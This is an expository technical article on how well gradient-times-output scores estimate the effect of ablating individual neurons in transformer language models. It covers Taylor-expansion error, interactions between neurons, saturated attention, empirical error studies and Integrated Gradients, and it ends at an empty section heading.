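# Gradient-times-output scores as estimates of neuron ablation: accuracy, interactions between neurons, and ranking errors

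## Neurons, ablation and the cost of measuring importance

Gradient times output (GxO) estimates how much a neural network's output depends on one of its neurons. The direct way to measure this is ablation: switch the neuron off, run the network again and compare the two outputs. A small present-day language model can have more than three hundred thousand neurons, so ablating each one takes a great deal of computation. GxO avoids the reruns by multiplying each neuron's output by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that neuron's output. One forward pass and one backward pass supply both factors for every neuron. Researchers use the scores to locate the neurons behind a particular behaviour and to decide which neurons a model can do without. The score is an approximation and can misjudge the effect of ablating one neuron. Even when it is right about every neuron individually,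 it can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many together.

### Where the neurons sit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in terms of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Each vector starts as a learned representation of its token, and each layer adds to it.

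Two blocks in each layer do the adding. The attention block has several heads, and each head forms a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so that information passes from one position to another. The MLP (or feed-forward) block treats each position separately, and most of the neurons are here. For an incoming vector $z$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_u x_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad x_u = g(z \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u).$$

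For each neuron $u$, the block takes the dot product of $z$ with the neuron's input weights and applies an activation function $g$ to get the neuron's output, $x_u$. The block then multiplies the neuron's output weights, a fixed vector, by $x_u$ and adds the product to the residual stream. A neuron therefore affects the rest of the network only through how much of this vector it adds. Attention heads also add to the stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and MLP neurons as the same kind of unit. Most of what follows about neurons applies to heads too.

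Modern models also normalize the residual vector before each block. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale and shift, giving $\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Either way, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one neuron's contribution changes the divisor and rescales everything else in the stream at that position.

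### One number to measure, and its gradient

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The output is therefore tens of thousands of numbers, and to measure a neuron's effect on it, we have to choose a single number, $F$. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, use the log-probability of the next generated token. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a logit difference. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

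A neuron's importance depends on the choice of $F$. The logit difference equals the difference between the two names' log-probabilities, so anything that raises both by the same amount cancels out. A neuron that only makes the next word more likely to be a name, without favouring either one, can have a sizeable effect on the log-probability of "Mary" and none on the logit difference.

A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to $F$. The gradient of $F$ with respect to a neuron's output $x$, written $\partial F/\partial x$, is the rate at which $F$ changes for a very small change in $x$, including the effects of that change through all later layers. A backward pass computes this derivative for every neuron by starting at $F$ and applying the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, with the weights held fixed. Training uses the same procedure to get derivatives with respect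 to the weights. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

### Ablation and its baselines

To ablate a neuron is to replace its output with a fixed value, the baseline, and to recompute everything that comes after it. The baseline is zero here unless stated otherwise. Let $F$ be the output of the intact network, $F_{i\to 0}$ the output with neuron $i$ ablated, and $F_{S\to 0}$ the output with all the neurons in a set $S$ ablated at once. The single-ablation effect and the joint-ablation effect are

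$$\Delta_i = F - F_{i\to 0}, \qquad \Delta_S = F - F_{S\to 0}.$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron was increasing $F$. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, and many drop the sign by taking the absolute value or the square.

Ablation can also use baselines other than zero. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's output with its average over a collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's output on another input drawn at random. In activation patching, the experimenter chooses that other input to differ from the original in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Zeroing a component disturbs the answer if the component matters for anything about the sentence, including that it is in English. Patching in the component's value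 from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark.

These operations give different numbers because they remove different things. A component's output is its average plus its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate deletion, the loss of the component's information, from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the later layers or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of a measured effect is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task much like Nanda's. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as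 zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their account, most of what zero ablation measured there was spoofing. Their components were whole heads and MLP blocks, which are much larger than single neurons, so these percentages may not apply to neurons.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for a range of grammatical phenomena and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the first five models are very close to zero, so both operations substitute almost the same value, while in GPT-2 they are often far from zero. In tests on reward models (models that score text for use in training), *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless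 Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation, and chose zero ablation.

Zero may also be a value that the neuron never takes. Zero outputs are routine in older models that use the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative number into zero. Newer models mostly use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, and Song and colleagues found almost no neurons with an output of exactly zero in Llama-3 and Phi-2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly calls zero arbitrary because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. This objection matters most when the aim is to explain what a neuron does. It matters little when the aim is to save computation, because a neuron that the hardware skips does contribute zero, so the full effect of zeroing it, including any spoofing, is exactly what needs to be measured.

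### Counting the passes

Exact ablation needs one forward pass per neuron per input, plus one for the intact network. Microsoft's Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, has 32 layers with 10,240 MLP neurons each, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face. Ablating each of these 327,680 neurons separately takes 327,680 forward passes for a single input, and one input is weak evidence of a neuron's general importance. Ablating every neuron once for each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Song and colleagues use, would take about 268 million passes, even with only one predicted token per question.

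GxO needs one forward and one backward pass per input. Using Nanda's rate for the backward pass, that equals about three forward passes, so for Phi-2 GxO takes roughly 109,000 times less compute than exact ablation. This slightly overstates GxO's advantage, because there are ways to speed up exact ablation. Storing the results of the layers before the ablated neuron and recomputing only the later ones halves the work on average. Researchers can also test coarse groups of neurons and split up only the promising ones, but neither method closes a gap of five orders of magnitude.

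The count grows again if each neuron is measured separately at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count $2.7 \cdot 10^9$ combinations of neuron and position for DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Measuring them all exactly would take one forward pass per combination.

### From pruning to attribution patching

The score predates large language models and comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. In 1988 Michael Mozer proposed multiplying each unit's output by a gate with the value 1 and using the derivative with respect to the gate to measure the unit's importance. By the chain rule, that derivative is the unit's output times its gradient, which is GxO, apart from the sign. In 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced Optimal Brain Damage, which uses second derivatives and requires more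 computation.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) brought the first-order score into modern practice. It removed feature maps, the grids of outputs that single convolutional filters produce, from image classifiers. The best criterion available, which the paper called the "oracle", was to ablate each feature map and measure the effect exactly. This was too slow for routine use, so the paper replaced it with the absolute value of gradient times activation. A follow-up, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), squared the score instead of taking its absolute value. It reported a rank correlation above 93% with a reliable estimate of the true importance, on networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

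Researchers later used the same quantity to explain networks rather than compress them. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used it to identify the part of an image network that computes a given feature. Nanda developed attribution patching while looking for a substitute for activation patching in language models that needs less compute. The attribution patching score is the gradient times the difference between the neuron's values on two inputs. If the value from the second input is replaced with zero, the score equals GxO up to sign. Kramár and colleagues credit Molchanov's group and Nanda, along with Michael Figurnov and colleagues, with the same first-order approximation.

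Pruning researchers still use gradient-times-output scores, but standards for what counts as efficient have changed. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) treats the backward pass itself as the problem, because computing and storing gradients for a large transformer takes so much time and memory.

### One neuron or a set of neurons

Both lines of work continue, and they use the score for different purposes. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied which neurons take part in which kinds of thinking. They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, from arithmetic to judging people's emotions, and measured how much the top 0.1% of neurons overlapped between tasks. Song and colleagues want to run a model on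 less hardware, so for each input they keep a fixed share of the neurons switched on, called the activation ratio, and skip the rest. At an activation ratio of 30%, Phi-2 would keep 3,072 of the 10,240 MLP neurons in each layer and switch off 229,376 across all layers.

The search for the neurons behind a behaviour can start with the effect of ablating each neuron separately, $\Delta_i$. Switching neurons off to save computation requires finding the set $S$ of 229,376 neurons whose joint ablation has the smallest effect, $\Delta_S$. The separate effects identify this set only if they sum to the joint effect, and often they do not. The difference, $\Delta_S - \sum_{i \in S}\Delta_i$, is the interaction.

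Two toy networks, each with two neurons that both output 1, show how large the interaction can be. In the first, $F = x_1 x_2$. Ablating either neuron takes $F$ from 1 to 0, so the single-ablation effects sum to 2, but ablating both also lowers $F$ by only 1. The interaction is therefore −1. GxO scores each neuron at exactly 1, which is correct for single ablations, but the sum of the scores is twice the joint effect. In the second network, $F$ is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Ablating one neuron changes nothing because the other still supplies the 1. Both single-ablation effects are 0 but the joint effect is 1, so removing every neuron that has no effect on its own would remove both and lose the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss these two cases as AND and OR gates. Their example of an OR gate in a real model is the spare attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when the usual ones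 are disabled.

Studies that score neurons individually also end up ablating them in sets. Han and colleagues checked their rankings by ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for a task together. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. This is good evidence that the group matters for that kind of task, but weaker evidence about any one member. The group would also exclude any neuron whose loss another neuron fully compensates for, because that neuron would have scored near zero.

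Testing sets of neurons directly is impractical at any useful scale. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) noted that an exact search would have to evaluate every possible subset, and the network they were pruning had 4,224 feature maps, which gives $2^{4224}$ subsets. The common shortcut is a one-shot ranking: score every neuron once, on the intact network, and remove those with the lowest scores. As *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) observes, this treats each unit's contribution as independent of the others. More accurate estimates of single-ablation effects would not fix this. Running all 327,680 passes on Phi-2 would give the exact effect of ablating each neuron, but a ranking by exact effects can still fail, as in the second toy network, where it would remove both neurons.

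## The first-order estimate and its error for a single neuron

GxO can be wrong about a neuron even when no other neuron is ablated with it. For a fixed input, we can treat the network's output as a function $F$ of this neuron's output alone. If the neuron outputs $x$ in the intact network, ablating it changes the network's output from $F(x)$ to $F(0)$, so the single-ablation effect is $F(x) - F(0)$.

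### Deriving the estimate

A Taylor expansion uses a function's derivatives at one point to approximate its value at another. Here the derivatives come from the intact network, where the neuron's output is $x$. The value we want is at zero, a step of $-x$ away:

$$F(0) = F(x) - xF'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2F''(x) - \tfrac{1}{6}x^3F'''(x) + \dots$$

Subtracting both sides from $F(x)$ gives the single-ablation effect:

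$$F(x) - F(0) = xF'(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2F''(x) + \tfrac{1}{6}x^3F'''(x) - \dots$$

GxO keeps $xF'(x)$ and drops the higher-order terms. The largest dropped term is usually the one containing the curvature, $F''(x)$, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the neuron's output changes.

As with the exact effect, a positive score means that the neuron raises $F$. Papers on attribution patching usually subtract in the opposite order and expand the effect as $F'\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}F''\delta^2 + \dots$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation. For ablation to zero, $\delta = -x$, so every term has the opposite sign to the one above.

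Integration by parts puts the whole error into one expression:

$$xF'(x) - \big[F(x) - F(0)\big] = \int_0^x t\,F''(t)\,dt.$$

GxO is therefore exact if $F$ is linear between 0 and $x$. If the curvature there never exceeds $C$ in size, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Cx^2$. This bound shrinks with the square of the output, while the score shrinks only in proportion to it, so GxO is most accurate for neurons whose outputs are close to zero.

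Dividing the second-order term by the score gives a rough relative error of $|xF''(x)/2F'(x)|$, which can be large when $x$ is large or $F'(x)$ is close to zero. A neuron with a tiny output therefore has a low score and little effect, but a neuron with a large output and a gradient near zero may have a considerable effect despite its low score.

### A worked example

A neuron's effect may level off as its output grows, as with $F(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$. If its output is 2, ablating it lowers $F$ by $1 - e^{-2} = 0.865$. The gradient at 2 is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so GxO gives 0.271, less than a third of the true effect. The second derivative is $-0.135$, so the second-order term, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 \cdot (-0.135)$, adds another 0.271 and brings the estimate to 0.541. The third- and fourth-order terms add 0.180 and 0.090, so the first four terms sum to 0.812, still below the true effect.

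The same function gives very different errors at other outputs:

| Neuron output $x$ | True effect | GxO | GxO plus second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.271 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.118 |

At an output of 0.2, GxO is about 10% too low, and adding the second-order term removes nearly all of the error. At an output of 5, the neuron has almost the largest effect this function allows, yet its GxO score is about a fifth of the score at 0.2. The second-order term does not help much there because the curve is nearly flat at 5. Its derivatives at that point are all small and barely reflect the steep part near zero, which accounts for most of the effect.

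### Keeping or discarding the sign

Song and colleagues compare GxO with two scores that discard its sign. SNIP, named after an earlier pruning method, is the absolute value $|xF'(x)|$, and the Fisher score is the square of the same quantity. On a single input, the two scores always rank neurons in the same order, and Song and colleagues plot them as one curve.

Mean absolute scores and mean squared scores can rank neurons differently when averaged over several inputs. Suppose one neuron scores 1 on each of ten inputs, while another scores 4 on one input and 0 on the other nine. The first neuron ranks higher by mean absolute value (1 against 0.4), but the second ranks higher by mean square (1.6 against 1). If signed scores are averaged instead, a neuron that raises $F$ on some inputs and lowers it on others can average to zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each input before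 averaging for this reason.

Discarding the sign also changes which neurons get removed. Suppose three neurons score 0.5, 0.01 and −0.4, and we must remove one. A signed ranking removes the neuron at −0.4, which should raise $F$ by about 0.4, while a ranking by absolute value removes the neuron at 0.01, which should barely change $F$. The absolute value is the natural choice when the aim is to preserve the output, and the signed score when a higher $F$ is welcome. Song and colleagues use the log-probability of the next token as $F$, so removing neurons with negative scores should make the model more confident in that token. In their test on Phi-2, the signed score preserved more accuracy than SNIP or Fisher, but the test switched off many neurons at once, so it does not show which score is closer to the effect of a single ablation.

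None of these choices reduces the approximation error, since all three scores are built from the same $xF'(x)$. Taking the absolute value can hide an error in sign. If the true effect is −0.2 and GxO gives 0.2, the two absolute values are equal.

### Where the curvature comes from

An MLP neuron's output only scales a fixed vector, which might suggest that $F$ should be a straight line in $x$. To see why it is not, split the computation into two parts, $F(x) = h(g(x))$. Here $g(x)$ is the vector of values that the neuron's output feeds into, and $h$ is the rest of the network. Differentiating twice gives

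$$F'' = g'^{\top} H_h\, g' + \nabla h \cdot g'',$$

where $H_h$ is the Hessian of $h$, the matrix of its second derivatives.

For an MLP neuron, $g(x) = r + x\,w^{\text{out}}$, where $r$ is everything else in the residual stream at that position. This is linear, so $g'' = 0$ and the term $\nabla h \cdot g''$ disappears. What remains is

$$F'' = (w^{\text{out}})^{\top} H_h\, w^{\text{out}}.$$

All of the curvature comes from later computation: normalization, the softmax inside attention, the activation functions of later neurons and, if $F$ is a log-probability, the final softmax. Even the output of a neuron in the last layer passes through the final normalization.

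Normalization alone can cause a large error. Suppose a neuron with output $x$ and output weights of length 1 adds to the residual stream, and the rest of the stream is at right angles to the neuron's direction and has length $c$. If $F$ is the component in the neuron's direction after the network divides the vector by its length, then $F(x) = x/\sqrt{x^2 + c^2}$, and GxO gives a fraction $c^2/(x^2 + c^2)$ of the true effect. With $x = 3$ and $c = 1$, the true effect is 0.949 and GxO gives 0.095, or 10% of it. With $x = 3$ and $c = 10$, the true effect is 0.287 and GxO gives 0.264, or 92%. The error is small when the neuron contributes a small part of the vector. One neuron among thousands usually does, but a whole layer may not. Nanda suspected for a similar reason that attribution patching would be worse for whole layers than for small components.

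The formula also shows why it matters whether we take a neuron's value before or after its activation function. Let $z$ be the neuron's input and $x = a(z)$ its output, writing $a$ for the activation function because $g$ already has another meaning. Then

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2} = F''(x)\,a'(z)^2 + F'(x)\,a''(z).$$

Setting $z$ to a new value leaves the rest of the network in the same state as setting $x$ to the matching output, so the true effect is identical. But an estimate that uses the gradient at $z$ is affected by the nonlinearity of the activation function as well as that of the later computation. Using the gradient at $x$, as GxO does, avoids the activation function's nonlinearity, so the response is closer to linear. Kramár and colleagues chose the output for these reasons.

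### Early evidence of failure

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared first-order estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They scored edges, the signals that pass from one component to another, rather than neurons. The linear fit was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects.

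To find out why, they took the edge with the most extreme score and moved its activation gradually from the original value to the replacement. The plot of $F$ was concave (it bent downwards), so its tangent lay above it and the first-order estimate of the output was too high. The replacement raised $F$ for this edge, so the estimated rise was too large. In the exponential example the curve is also concave, but ablation lowers $F$, so GxO underestimates the fall. Concavity can therefore make the estimated effect too large or too small, depending on whether the change raises or lowers $F$.

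Despite the weak fit, first-order scores recovered known circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given task) better on average than ACDC, a slower method based on exact patching. Scores can separate edges with large effects from edges with very small ones without accurately estimating the size of each effect. The docstring model has only attention layers, so its $R^2$ is not evidence about MLP neurons.

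Syed and colleagues also point out that the estimate fails completely when $F$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predicted probabilities are from those of the intact network. This divergence is never negative and is zero for the intact network, so the intact network is at a minimum and every gradient there is zero. GxO would therefore score every neuron at zero, however much damage its ablation does.

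Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large effects and low scores, and found two common causes. The first is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector with key vectors and passing the resulting logits through a softmax. If only one key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the key's logit, relative to the other keys, is 6 on the original input and −2 on the replacement. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.020, about 44 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. A neuron's output affects the queries and keys of later heads indirectly, through the residual stream, so a milder version of the problem can reach neurons too.

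The other cause is cancellation. A neuron affects $F$ directly, because the vector it adds stays in the residual stream up to the final layer, and indirectly, because later layers respond to that vector. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Cancellation magnifies the relative error caused by curvature. If the response were linear, the estimates of both effects would be exact, and so would their sum.

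Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with replacement values from a prompt about Beijing and China. They examined the three underestimated neurons whose estimates improved most when they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts cancellation. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The problem depended heavily on the pair of prompts, and averaging over many pairs reduced it.

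Both causes produce false negatives, which are harder to catch than false positives. A researcher can run the actual ablation on the highest-scoring neurons and discard any that turn out not to matter, but will probably never test a neuron near the bottom of the list. If the researcher uses the scores to choose which neurons to switch off, a false negative means switching off an important neuron.

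### How large the error is

Song and colleagues find that GxO preserves about as much task accuracy in Phi-2 as Integrated Gradients, a more compute-intensive score that averages the gradient between zero and $x$. They conclude that the terms GxO drops are small. This evidence is indirect, because two scores can give similar accuracy while differing on many individual neurons. The better test is to compare the estimates with exact interventions on one component at a time.

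Zhang and Wang did this in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), using models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete a fact, supply the right name in sentences like Nanda's, or, in a task called Greater-Than, complete the second year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that it was later than the first. The replacement activations came from a prompt with the names swapped for the name task, and from a prompt with one token replaced at random for the other two. $F$ was the log-probability of the correct next token.

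Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers attention heads, not neurons, in 14 pairings of a model with a task. For each pairing, they took the five heads with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors in those heads' scores, and divided by the range of true effects. This top-5 error ran from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on facts. Errors were highest on facts, exceeding 41% in all five models tested, while the name task gave errors of 15% to 22%. Larger models did not reliably have lower errors. Gemma-2-9B, the largest, had an error of 60.8% on facts.

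Neither end of this range is a reliable measure of curvature. The paper notes that Greater-Than needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens and that Gemma's tokenizer splits them, so the 7.4% is doubtful. The next-lowest figure is 14.8%. At the high end, Integrated Gradients should approach the exact effect of patching a head if it averages over enough points, but with ten points it only reduced the error from 68.7% to 63.9%. Either ten points were far too few or most of that error does not come from curvature.

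Most heads had much smaller errors than the top five. Across all heads and prompts, the median relative error was between 4.1% and 7.4%, depending on the model. This measure and the one used for the top five divide by different quantities, so they are not directly comparable, but individual cases confirm that the estimate can be far off for an important head. One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, has a true effect of 0.765 on the name task and a first-order estimate of 0.174. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by true effect and 27th by estimate. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.404, about half the true value, much as in the exponential example at $x = 2$.

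The results for neurons are in the paper's appendix. These are median relative errors, before and after adding the second-order term:

| Component | Model | First-order estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
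| Neurons, before activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

GxO uses outputs after the activation function, where the first-order error is only 4.3% or 6.2%. Zhang and Wang report that adding the second-order term removed 7% of the error in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. These are percentages of an already small error, most of which was not second-order. The remaining error could come from higher-order terms or from rounding, since the effect of one neuron is tiny, but the paper does not separate these.

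### Does the curvature come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence is from neurons taken before the activation function. In three model families, the curvature of $F$ with respect to the neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the activation function, and the correlation between the two curvatures was 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

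Zhang and Wang compare the curvature of $F$ with the activation function's curvature $a''(z)$ alone, but the formula for $d^2F/dz^2$ multiplies $a''(z)$ by $F'(x)$, the gradient at the neuron's output. This gradient differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the activation function produced all of the curvature. A correction without the gradient would also fail, because it would not be in units of $F$.

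Their error figures suggest that the activation function is the main source of error for these neurons. Setting a neuron's input or its output has the same true effect and involves the same later layers, but the median error is about 35% for inputs and 4% to 6% for outputs. A separate test on the last layer of Pythia-410M supports this. With a raw logit as $F$, the final normalization is almost the only nonlinearity after a neuron in that layer, but the error for inputs was still 33.3%. With log-probability as $F$, it was 40.9%, so the final softmax added some of the error, but not most of it.

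Zhang and Wang's claim holds by construction for attention heads and neuron outputs, because both enter the residual stream linearly and any curvature must arise later. In the two Pythia models, this later curvature caused little error for neuron outputs.

Zhang and Wang also propose identifying unreliable scores by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. For GxO this ratio is $|xF''(x)/2F'(x)|$, which equals 1 in the exponential example at $x = 2$. They tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons (taken before the activation function) in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were wrong by that much. The ratio is therefore better for choosing which scores to check than for deciding which ones are wrong.

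### Zero ablation and sparse-autoencoder latents

The neuron errors of 4% to 6% come from replacing a value with one from another prompt. Setting a value to zero can be a larger change. Zhang and Wang set attention heads to zero and found median errors between 9.4% and 19.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 18.3% with zero and 7.4% with values from a prompt containing a random token. On the name task in Pythia-410M, however, zero gave a smaller error than values from another prompt. They report no figure for zeroing neuron outputs, so GxO's error in its usual setting could well exceed 4% to 6%.

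*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides a closer test of zero ablation, using sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. Each direction has a latent, a number giving its strength on the current input. Zeroing a latent, like ablating an MLP neuron, subtracts its value times a fixed vector from the residual stream. The first-order prediction has the same form as GxO, summed over token positions.

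They zeroed latents one at a time at every position but the first and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the prediction. They used one layer in each of four models and between 1,782 and 29,180 combinations of prompt and latent per model:

| Model | Correct sign | Correlation with true effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 |
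| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 |

The percentages leave out ablations that had no effect, and the correlations are averages over tasks. The scores usually predicted correctly whether a latent raised or lowered the answer's probability, but their accuracy in predicting the size of the effect varied much more between models. A correlation of 0.6 means the scores explain only about a third of the variation, so in the Gemma models they are a rough guide to how much each latent matters. A statistical test had already selected the latents as related to the task, so they were not a random sample.

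One prompt for Gemma-2-9B, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", shows why the gradient is still useful. Zeroing one latent raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.201 standard deviations, measured across prompts, and the predicted increase was 0.224. Zeroing another changed the activations four times as much but raised the log-probability by only 0.015 standard deviations, and the predicted increase was 0.012. Ranking the two latents by the size of the activation change alone would have put them in the wrong order. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results and present it as an illustration.

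The gradient has to come from the same prompt as the latent's value. When Guo and colleagues replaced that gradient with the average over similar prompts, the mean error roughly doubled in GPT-2, from 0.026 to 0.054, and nearly quadrupled in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhang and Wang found a much closer fit for latents in GPT-2, with correlations of 0.9996 or higher between first-order estimates and exact effects. They tested a single task and replaced latents with their values from a prompt with the names swapped, while Guo and colleagues set latents to zero on several tasks. If swapping the names changed the latents less than setting them to zero, that would explain at least part of the difference.

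Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the change directly, by adding multiples of a latent's direction at the final position of the prompt. For changes of a quarter of a standard deviation, the gradient predicted the response with an $R^2$ above 0.999. When the change equalled the latent's largest observed value, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the preselected latents. At five times that value, this share was 65% to 74%.

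Rankings also got worse as the changes grew. Guo and colleagues checked whether the gradient identified the latent with the largest response in 28 combinations of model and task. It succeeded in all 28 for changes of one standard deviation, in 16 for changes equal to the largest observed value, and in 5 for changes five times that value, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These tests are also more lenient than ablation, because Guo and colleagues averaged the responses to pushing the latent in each direction, which cancels the second-order term. Ablation moves the value in only one direction, so that term remains in the error.

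## Integrated Gradients as a costlier reference

GxO uses the gradient only at the neuron's actual output, so it misses any change in the gradient as the output is reduced to zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient at many points between the actual output and zero. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2017 to measure how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output, and other researchers later applied it to neurons. Song and colleagues use it as the accurate but computationally intensive standard for judging GxO. Researchers now use the name for several methods, but only one of them measures the single-ablation effect.

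### Averaging the gradient

Suppose one neuron moves from 0 to its actual output $x$ while the other neurons in its layer keep their outputs and the later layers respond. IG multiplies $x$ by the average gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = x\int_0^1 F'(\alpha x)\,d\alpha.$$

Substituting $t = \alpha x$ and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \int_0^x F'(t)\,dt = F(x) - F(0).$$

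This equals the single-ablation effect exactly, however curved $F$ is. The equality still holds when $F$ has corners, such as those produced by ReLU, because $F$ stays continuous and has a gradient on either side of each corner.

In practice the integral becomes a sum over $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_n(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}x\right).$$

This version takes each gradient at the right-hand end of its step, so the last one is at $x$ itself. With $n = 1$ it is GxO. For the function $F(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$ at $x = 2$, more steps bring the estimate close to the true effect:

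| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GxO (one right-endpoint step) | 0.271 |
| 10 right-endpoint steps | 0.781 |
| 50 right-endpoint steps | 0.847 |
| 10 midpoint steps | 0.863 |
| True effect | 0.865 |

The right-endpoint sums are too low because this function's gradient falls as $x$ grows, which makes it lowest at the right-hand end of each step. The shortfall is roughly $\frac{x}{2n}[F'(0) - F'(x)]$, so halving it takes twice as many steps. Using the midpoint of each step takes the same number of gradient evaluations and cancels most of the error, and the remaining error shrinks as $1/n^2$. Ten midpoint steps give a smaller error here than fifty right-endpoint steps, so we can't judge the accuracy of an IG score from the number of steps alone.

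IG also gives good estimates in cases where GxO fails badly. At $x = 5$ on the same curve, the true effect is 0.993. GxO gave 0.034, while IG with ten midpoint steps gives 0.983. In the saturated-attention example, the true drop is 0.878, and IG gives 0.833 using ten steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each step nearer the original value.

When Integrated Gradients (IG) moves one neuron at a time, ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes per neuron, while direct ablation takes just one forward pass beyond the run of the intact network. Fifty steps take about as much compute as 150 forward passes. IG then uses far more compute than the exact measurement it approximates. It can save compute only if each pass scores many neurons, which means moving them together.

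### Three paths under one name

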